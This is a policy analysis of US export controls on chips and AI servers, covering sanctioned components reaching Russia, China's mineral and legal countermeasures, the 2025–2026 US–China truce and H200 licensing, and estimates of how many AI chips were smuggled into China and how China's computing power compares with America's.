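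There is less evidence that the order had a lasting effect on China. Russia's imports of industrial equipment from all countries fell by roughly half in 2024, according to The Insider's reading of customs records, which fits the timing of the payment problems. But China remained the source of most listed goods, and the premium it charged Russia did not jump after the order. China's total exports to Russia then rose by more than 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT (2026). That total includes cars and clothes as well as electronics, but it shows that the two countries had found ways to pay each other on a large scale. Although the order had no expiry date, its effect on Chinese trade seems to have faded within about two years, while some suppliers in India and Malaysia left and, as far as the data show, did not return.

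### Western parts in weapons, and AI chips in Russia

By the end of 2023 Ukrainian officials had identified about 2,800 foreign components in Russian weapons. Companies based in the coalition countries had made 95 per cent of them, and American companies alone 72 per cent. These counts cover only the parts investigators recorded, so they don't show how many of each Russia bought, or whether it bought them before the controls. Still, the experts who took the weapons apart saw no clear shift to Russian or Chinese substitutes. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia's missile output rose from about 50 to 115 a month over the same period.

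More recent reports also found that sanctioned goods were reaching Russia. In February 2026 Militarnyi's *Researchers Identify 160 Companies Supplying Western Components to Russian Defense Industry*, which describes an investigation by The Insider, reported that around 10,000 Russian companies imported sanctioned goods worth more than $22 billion in 2024, and that over 2,000 of them were contractors to major arms makers. The navigation systems of Russia's Geran attack drones still used programmable chips from Xilinx, an American brand that AMD owns. Risinger and Hilgenstock noted in July that Ukrainian authorities were still regularly finding Western components.

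There is much less evidence about AI chips. The server makers Supermicro, Dell and IBM were among the fifteen largest producers of the battlefield goods that Russia imported in 2023, with roughly $90 million to $115 million each, but those totals don't show how many of the machines held AI processors. In the clearest case, Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight Nvidia or AMD processors, so the shipments could have contained almost 9,000 processors. The shipments coincided with the surge in India's electronics sales and may explain much of it.

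If so, the threat to the banks stopped the largest known flow of AI chips to Russia, but only after most of the chips had arrived. A cluster of nine thousand such chips would be considerable for Russia, though modest for an American AI company.

### Threats and what followed

North Korea's threats were far worse than anything it did to the states that sanctioned it. Within a few months of threatening those who voted for the December 2017 measures, it had suspended its long-range tests and was preparing for a summit with the United States. It gave the monitoring team a "stern warning" of "negative consequences" after the team's first report, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*. No military attack on the team's members followed. In September 2026, North Korea promised to "strongly counter" attempts to obstruct its development.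 When eleven countries and the EU called for continued enforcement that October, it answered that sanctions would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

Ukraine is the one odd exception. It voted for the sanctions as a member of the Security Council in December 2017, and seven years later more than 11,000 North Korean soldiers went to fight its army. They went because Russia needed troops and could pay for them, and there is no sign that Ukraine's vote was a reason.

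Vladimir Putin named sanctions among his reasons for putting Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert in February 2022. Russia has not used nuclear weapons since, and its retaliation was mostly economic. It cut off gas to several European customers, seized the local businesses of some Western firms and legalized importing branded goods without the brand owner's consent. European governments also blame Russia for arson and parcel bombs on their territory, though these probably have more to do with military aid to Ukraine than with export controls.

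The most damaging response, which neither government had announced, was that each began to break the sanctions on the other. Russia got shells, missiles and soldiers, and North Korea got fuel, air defences, a market for its workers and the end of UN monitoring. A government that sanctions several adversaries at once gives them a reason to trade with each other, and if one of them has a veto in the Security Council, it can protect the rest.

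### Cheap chips and AI servers as goods to police

The world buys nearly a trillion chips a year, most of them inexpensive parts for cars, appliances and medical devices (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Russia's needs are tiny by comparison. Before the war, it bought an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of listed goods. Risinger and colleagues point out that China buys so many of the same goods that any resale to Russia doesn't show up in the totals. A leak of 1 per cent could be enough to supply a missile industry.

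Manufacturers sell these chips through distributors, who sell to other distributors, and the chips are small enough that many fit in a suitcase. Ukrainian victims of Russian air strikes have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas for letting components reach Russian weapons. The companies argue that they did not make the sales themselves.

AI servers are easier to track. In a smuggling case Gerut describes, US prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million, about $227,000 each, while pretending that the buyers were in Thailand. The seller's own compliance checks stopped the order. A machine at that price has a serial number and few possible makers. It is too heavy to carry, needs a building with a large power supply and works best with the manufacturer's support, which Nvidia says it refuses to provide for diverted systems. Inspectors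 can also count the servers in a data centre, whereas nobody can count the microcontrollers in a country's factories.

In other ways, expensive goods such as AI servers are harder to control. The profit on a single shipment can justify forging papers and setting up a fake company. A missile must have its chips on board, but an engineer in Moscow could rent an AI server in another country without importing anything. A weapons factory also uses up its chips, so slower deliveries keep disrupting its production, while each server that gets through adds to a stock that can run for years. An early warning to the banks is therefore much more useful than a late one.

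## How has China answered the chip controls?

China has answered the chip controls mainly by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that foreign factories need, and by steering its own companies away from American chips. It has also passed laws against complying with foreign sanctions and pressured individual firms. In late 2025 the mineral controls helped persuade Washington to suspend a far-reaching new rule, but they did not stop Washington from tightening the chip controls again in November 2026. Beijing threatened to retaliate, though as of early December it was still keeping to the two countries' trade truce.

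### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

China adopted its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in June 2021. The law lets officials act against anyone who helps to make or carry out "discriminatory" measures against Chinese citizens or firms. Officials can refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. Article 12 also forbids any organisation or person to carry out such measures, and a Chinese firm that loses money because of the measures can sue in a Chinese court.

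The Commerce Ministry's "blocking rules" of January 2021 cover foreign laws that stop Chinese firms from doing normal business with third countries. The ministry can order firms to disregard such a law, and firms can ask to be exempted from the order. The blocking rules seem to cover the American rule of November 2026, since it can stop a Malaysian data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company. But Beijing could do little to a data centre operator that has no business in China.

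These laws can leave a foreign company with no safe choice. Suppose the United States adds a German supplier's Chinese customer to its Entity List. If the supplier keeps selling controlled goods to the customer, it risks an American fine like Bosch's, and if it stops, the customer can sue in China. In practice, the supplier can often find a commercial reason to end the contract. Beijing also has reason to enforce the laws sparingly, because strict enforcement would drive away foreign investors.

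The ministry has a simpler tool, the Unreliable Entity List, which it can use to bar foreign firms from trading with China or investing there. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and had published studies of Huawei's.

China passed more laws of this kind in 2026. On 30 November, three US agencies warned companies about the laws, claiming that Beijing was trying to stop firms from finding suppliers elsewhere, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the laws were defensive and did not target any particular country, Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reported.

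### Minerals and magnets

China's mineral controls work much like the American chip controls. Exporters must apply for a licence, and officials can refuse it, delay it or ask who the final user is.

| Announced | Goods | Foreign buyers affected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Gallium, germanium | All, by licence | In force |
| August 2024 | Antimony, superhard materials | All, by licence | In force |
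| December 2024 | All of the above, with stricter checks on graphite | American buyers, by a general ban | Suspended to 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them | All, by licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some goods made abroad | All, by licence | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China announced a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium and germanium are used in chips, radar and infrared optics, and antimony in ammunition. The notice also bans sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), that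 clause has stayed in force throughout the truce, and Beijing has suspended only the general ban. The military ban serves to deny these goods to the American military, while the general ban looks like coercion, since Beijing has made it depend on the state of the trade talks.

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. China refines most of the world's supply. China imposed the April 2025 controls in response to President Trump's tariffs rather than any chip rule, but Beijing learned from them how quickly a shortage could spread. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked parts.

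China's hold on the market varies widely by mineral. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of mined antimony. Other countries could produce more gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium, but new plants take years to build. China's leverage is therefore greatest soon after a ban and weakens as buyers find other sources.

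The controls of 9 October 2025 also covered some goods made outside China. A magnet maker in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence to sell to an American customer if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the magnet's value, or if it had used Chinese technology to make the magnet. China had long condemned such claims over foreign-made goods as "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington made them through the foreign direct product rule. Beijing could hope to enforce its version for the same reason Washington can, because foreign manufacturers depend on further supplies. China suspended the rules on foreign-made goods in November, before they were due to take effect on 1 December.

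### Pressure on individual firms

Chinese regulators have also acted against particular companies, usually under laws unrelated to sanctions. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The regulator published no technical evidence. Chinese buyers could turn to Samsung, SK Hynix and local suppliers, so the ban did China little harm.

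Nvidia is harder for China to do without. In December 2024 China's competition regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that it had, which lets Beijing threaten the company with a fine. The Cyberspace Administration also summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden means of remote control, which Nvidia denied.

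Nexperia is a Dutch maker of common chips that cost a few cents each, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over the company's decisions, saying it feared the loss of technology and production. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production. China began to allow exports for civilian use after the American and Chinese presidents met in Busan, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

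### Limits on China's own purchases

Beijing began subsidising chipmakers long before the American controls. The third round of its main investment fund for the industry, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The controls strengthened the argument for this spending and gave officials a reason to protect domestic chipmakers from Nvidia.

When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, but about $50 million in the quarter to October. Beijing's advice probably explains only part of the fall, because all sales in the later quarter also needed an American licence, which had not been required until April 2025.

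Officials have since treated the H200 similarly, though less strictly. By July 2026 they had told leading technology companies to expect permission to buy limited numbers for training models, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. This policy suits a government that wants both good models now and a market for its own chipmakers.

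Chinese AI companies bear most of the cost. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. Chinese companies clearly still want American chips, despite official advice against them.

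### The exchange of autumn 2025

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of listed firms, many of them Chinese. China announced its wider rare-earth controls ten days later. Chinese officials could hardly have drafted such detailed rules in ten days, so they had probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion. Trump then threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November.

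Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce.

| | Paused or reduced | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Affiliates Rule; port fees on Chinese ships; half of a 20 per cent tariff connected with the drug fentanyl | The chip and equipment controls of 2022–2024; other tariffs |
| China | The October rare-earth controls; the general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers; its boycott of US soybeans | The April rare-earth licences; the ban on sales to the US military |

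Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* reports two analysts' differing views of the result. Joe Mazur of the consultancy Trivium China thought it vindicated a policy of "never striking first but always striking back". Emily Kilcrease of the think tank CNAS saw both sides withdrawing steps they had taken since January 2025. Her reading fits the list of concessions better, but it leaves out that both sides learned Washington would give up an export control under pressure, even one it had justified on national security grounds. Washington had made a similar trade in July 2025, when it lifted curbs on chip-design software under an earlier understanding about rare earths.

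China has allowed mineral exports since then, though perhaps grudgingly. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, cites trade journal figures showing that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026. Only 9.6 per cent, about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. US officials have repeatedly complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Slow licensing could explain the low share, but so could faster growth in other markets or American buyers turning to new suppliers. US defence contractors are barred from buying Chinese magnets from 1 January 2027.

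### The H200 chips: licensed, shipped and delivered

When BIS began to review H200 applications case by case in January 2026, it attached conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Each chip had to be tested in the United States, where it also incurred a 25 per cent tariff.

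Reports of what happened next seem to contradict each other. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November 2026 that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals, issued from December 2025 to May 2026, covered H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Yet in February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy, but Reuters found that no chips had reached them.

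Both reports can be true, because a licence only permits a sale. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the records released by the committee listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the same committee on 14 July that deliveries had begun but were "very few".

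Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a US official could count these chips as exported before Beijing had approved their import. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. If "several" means five, they had received about 50,000 in total, or about 6 per cent of the number licensed.

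Nvidia's accounts do not fit the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips. In the quarter to 25 October, the company recorded $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. At the unofficial price of a year earlier, roughly $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that revenue would equal about 64,000 chips. For it to cover 600,000, each chip would have had to sell for $4,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or may have recorded them as sales to middlemen elsewhere. Reuters' sources may also have overstated the number. The low estimate of 50,000 chips delivered fits Nvidia's revenue much better.

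On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned a few days earlier amid scrutiny of the company's business with China but was back in his post by 24 November. The H200 episode is a poor example of China winning a concession by retaliating, because Washington offered more chips than Beijing was willing to accept.

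### From the November 2026 rule to the January deadline

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented this as time to see whether a larger deal was possible. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for a regional summit, BIS issued the remote-access rule. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry could act on the threat simply by letting the suspension of the general minerals ban lapse on 27 November, as scheduled.

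Trump and Xi met on 19 November. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, though Xi urged both sides to manage their differences and prevent escalation. Five days later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that the extension lasts only two months and leaves the general licensing system in place. Beijing can therefore restore the ban soon after the truce expires.

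Relations worsened again within days. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, a level China had already accepted in its agreement with the Trump administration. On 30 November China, citing national security, announced export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, which will apply to buyers in all countries from 29 December. These controls may be the countermeasure the ministry had threatened, but they do little harm to American chipmakers and data centres. On 1 December the ministry was still complaining about the remote-access rule, which remained in force. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

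### Has retaliation limited the controls or only delayed them?

The argument that Chinese retaliation has limited how far American controls can go rests largely on Washington's inaction after October 2025. The Affiliates Rule stayed suspended. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, to avoid a clash with Beijing. By July the department had added no Chinese company for about nine months, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Trump told reporters in November, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China allowed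 exports of the minerals.

Other motives could explain some of this restraint. Trump wanted a trade deal and soybean sales, and Nvidia lobbied hard for access to China. He might have held back even if China had no rare earths.

The November 2026 rule is the best evidence that retaliation has changed the timing of controls more than their direction. Washington issued it during the truce, eleven days before the suspension of the minerals ban was due to lapse. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, so the rule threatens a major source of that power. Washington also kept its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, though Trump has suggested allowing them in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington presented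 the rule as closing loopholes rather than adding a restriction. If Beijing accepts that description, BIS can tighten enforcement considerably without formally breaking the truce.

Beijing has reasons to hold back. Restoring the rare-earth controls would end a truce that lowered tariffs on Chinese exports and give foreign buyers another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV that Beijing attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration and regards Trump as its best protection against worse ones. That view gives Beijing an incentive not to embarrass him.

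Chinese retaliation seems to have made some controls too damaging for Washington to keep, without setting a firm limit on all of them. It worked best against the Affiliates Rule, which hit thousands of companies at once when American factories had few sources of magnets outside China. It has not reversed the main controls on advanced chips and equipment, and it did not prevent a narrower rule a year later. This judgement is based on only a few exchanges, one of which is still unfolding.

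The next few months could change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and are calling for stricter controls. The MATCH Act, already before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat it as a red line. The idea of a ceiling will be hard to defend if Washington revives the Affiliates Rule or passes the bill and China only complains, but it will look much stronger if China cuts off magnets and Washington retreats again.

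## How many banned chips reach China, and how far do the controls hold it back?

Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand banned AI chips into China by the end of 2025, although nobody can count them directly. The most detailed estimate is that they equal 660,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, about a third of the total inside the country. China also makes its own chips, imports some legally and rents others in foreign data centres. Even with all these sources, it has far less computing power than the United States and pays more for it. Yet its best AI models are only about six months behind the best American ones.

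### From known cases to a total

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These cover twelve cases involving about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed seems to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported.

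Most of these allegations have yet to face a court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But investigators have surely missed other shipments. The simplest way to allow for those is to divide by the share of smuggling that investigators detect:

total smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ share detected

Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25 per cent of chip smuggling. Its main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60. The 25 per cent estimate is based partly on research into other crimes, which suggests that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. Drug smuggling is a poorer comparison, because catching a repeat chip smuggler can expose years of earlier sales.

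At 25 per cent, simple division gives a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own median from this method is only about 530,000, because it discounts the allegations before dividing. It assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then takes off roughly another 20 per cent for inaccurate reports. With the middle of each range, the sum is:

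(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The 30,000 stands for the ten smaller cases. Dividing 153,000 instead of 282,000 by the share detected nearly halves every result.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column comes close to Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle row is still a little above Epoch's median, probably because Epoch's simulation draws many values from each range and this calculation uses only the middle ones. The result depends mostly on the share detected, and no evidence from chip smuggling itself shows whether 10, 25 or 80 per cent is right.

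### Counting the sellers in China

The second estimate, from Epoch AI, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year. Selling these chips is legal there, and dealers look for customers fairly openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. For that year, Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips.

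If 75 dealers handled 2,000 chips each, they would have handled 150,000 in all. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, because some companies arrange their own smuggling. The total would then be about 183,000 chips (150,000 ÷ 0.82). For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

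The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two methods, with more weight on the known cases, which have firmer quantities. Its median of 660,000 is nevertheless closer to the estimate with less weight, because both methods allow a small chance of a very large total. For example, if each method gave 2, 5 or 14 with equal probability, each would have a median of 5, but the average of one draw from each would have a median of 8.

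Averaging also narrows the range, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The true uncertainty is probably wider than this published range, because the narrowing is fully justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times traced to Chinese dealers in 2025 may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment.

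Epoch AI estimates that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35 per cent of the computing power inside China at the median, with a range from 20 per cent to more than half. These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Other estimates, and what the records show

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

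- **2024:** 136,000 chips (103,000 H100-equivalents) for CNAS and 169,000 chips (159,000 H100-equivalents) for Epoch AI.
- **2025:** 216,000 chips (312,000 H100-equivalents) for ChinaTalk and 280,000 chips (480,000 H100-equivalents) for Epoch AI.

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips were newer models, including many B200s in 2025. ChinaTalk's total for the two years is 452,000 H100-equivalents. That is probably slightly too high on its own assumptions, because ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as an H100, although many were older A100s with about a third of the computing power.

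The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI copied much of its method for counting sellers from the same CNAS study. All three also rely on the same few news reports and prosecutions. A single new case can change an estimate a good deal. The Supermicro indictment, for example, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

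Public records show far smaller flows. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and smugglers have good reason to mislabel them, so its findings prove that the trade exists but not how large it is.

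Customs data can help check smuggling estimates without relying on dealers or informers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At Supermicro prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because two countries often record the same goods differently when they travel through a third. Still, its size makes the lowest smuggling estimates harder to believe.

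No comparable study covers 2026. The Institute for Progress assumed in its forecasts that smugglers would take 4 per cent of the chips American companies planned to make, or 276,000, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

### Chips that China imports, makes and rents

ChinaTalk added up every source of computing power in April 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
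|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The legal imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but are more useful than that many H100s for running finished models. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing power Chinese models would need and also reached about 2.8 million. The two writers compared estimates only after finishing, but both stress that the true figure could be very different.

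More recent estimates are higher, partly because Chinese companies have continued to add chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on a study by the Institute for Progress, gives 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million for 2027. American-designed chips would supply about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. The study projects that rented computing power will grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly a third of the total, by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips would add another 7 per cent, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents, according to The Business Times.

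The Institute for Progress made that forecast before the November 2026 rule on remote access. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals made up about a fifth of China's computing power when the rule appeared. The April estimate was higher, at more than a third, but the difference comes from a new model of the market, since rentals grew in the meantime. Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

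Rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they are newer than most chips inside China and sit in the larger clusters that developers need to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power suitable for that work, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In its model, every 10% of rented computing power that the rule stops sets back China's growth in such computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore set back that growth by just over five months, with probably a shorter delay in model quality.

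### Huawei's chips and data centres

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Huawei's output for the year therefore comes to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

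The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. About a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half use a slower kind of Chinese memory. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's processor production. It calculates that China's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But phones and other products need the same lines, and a processor without suitable memory is of little use for AI. The two assessments are compatible if China can make many more processors than it can equip with suitable memory.

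Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. Its current capacity is about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger cluster of Huawei chips, at a site ByteDance may use, holds 123,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 388,000 by late 2027.

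The AI developer DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of the better version of the Ascend 950 for its own centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That would be half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make of that version in 2026, but only about 80,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek plans to run its models on the chips and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed that version for more demanding work.

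### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, about seven times China's share of about 10 per cent, which includes the chips China makes itself. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead in computing power for training at about sixteenfold. The two ratios measure different things, since Epoch AI's counts all chips by country and leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Another Epoch AI estimate is that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than half of ChinaTalk's total for China.

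The export controls are only one cause of this gap. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, also lack capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the five largest American spenders would spend $764 billion that year and four Chinese ones would spend $102 billion.

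By those projections, the Americans outspend the Chinese by about 7.5 to 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. Multiplying the two gives a twelvefold difference in how much computing power each side can buy (7.5 × 1.6 = 12), which is close to sixteen. This suggests that spending accounts for more of the gap than price does. But the calculation leaves out any effect the controls have on spending, and Alibaba or ByteDance would probably budget more if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

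### What Chinese developers say and do

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Demand for chips since then supports his claim. Black-market prices for American AI chips doubled in the few months to July 2026, Expansión reported. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to Washington for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in South-East Asia, but BIS returned the request without a decision. Outlook Business reports that DeepSeek also wants more Huawei chips than it can get.

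In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei competes with Nvidia, so it has a reason to say this. American officials, by contrast, have underestimated Chinese production. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's current estimate. Foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled may explain much of the difference.

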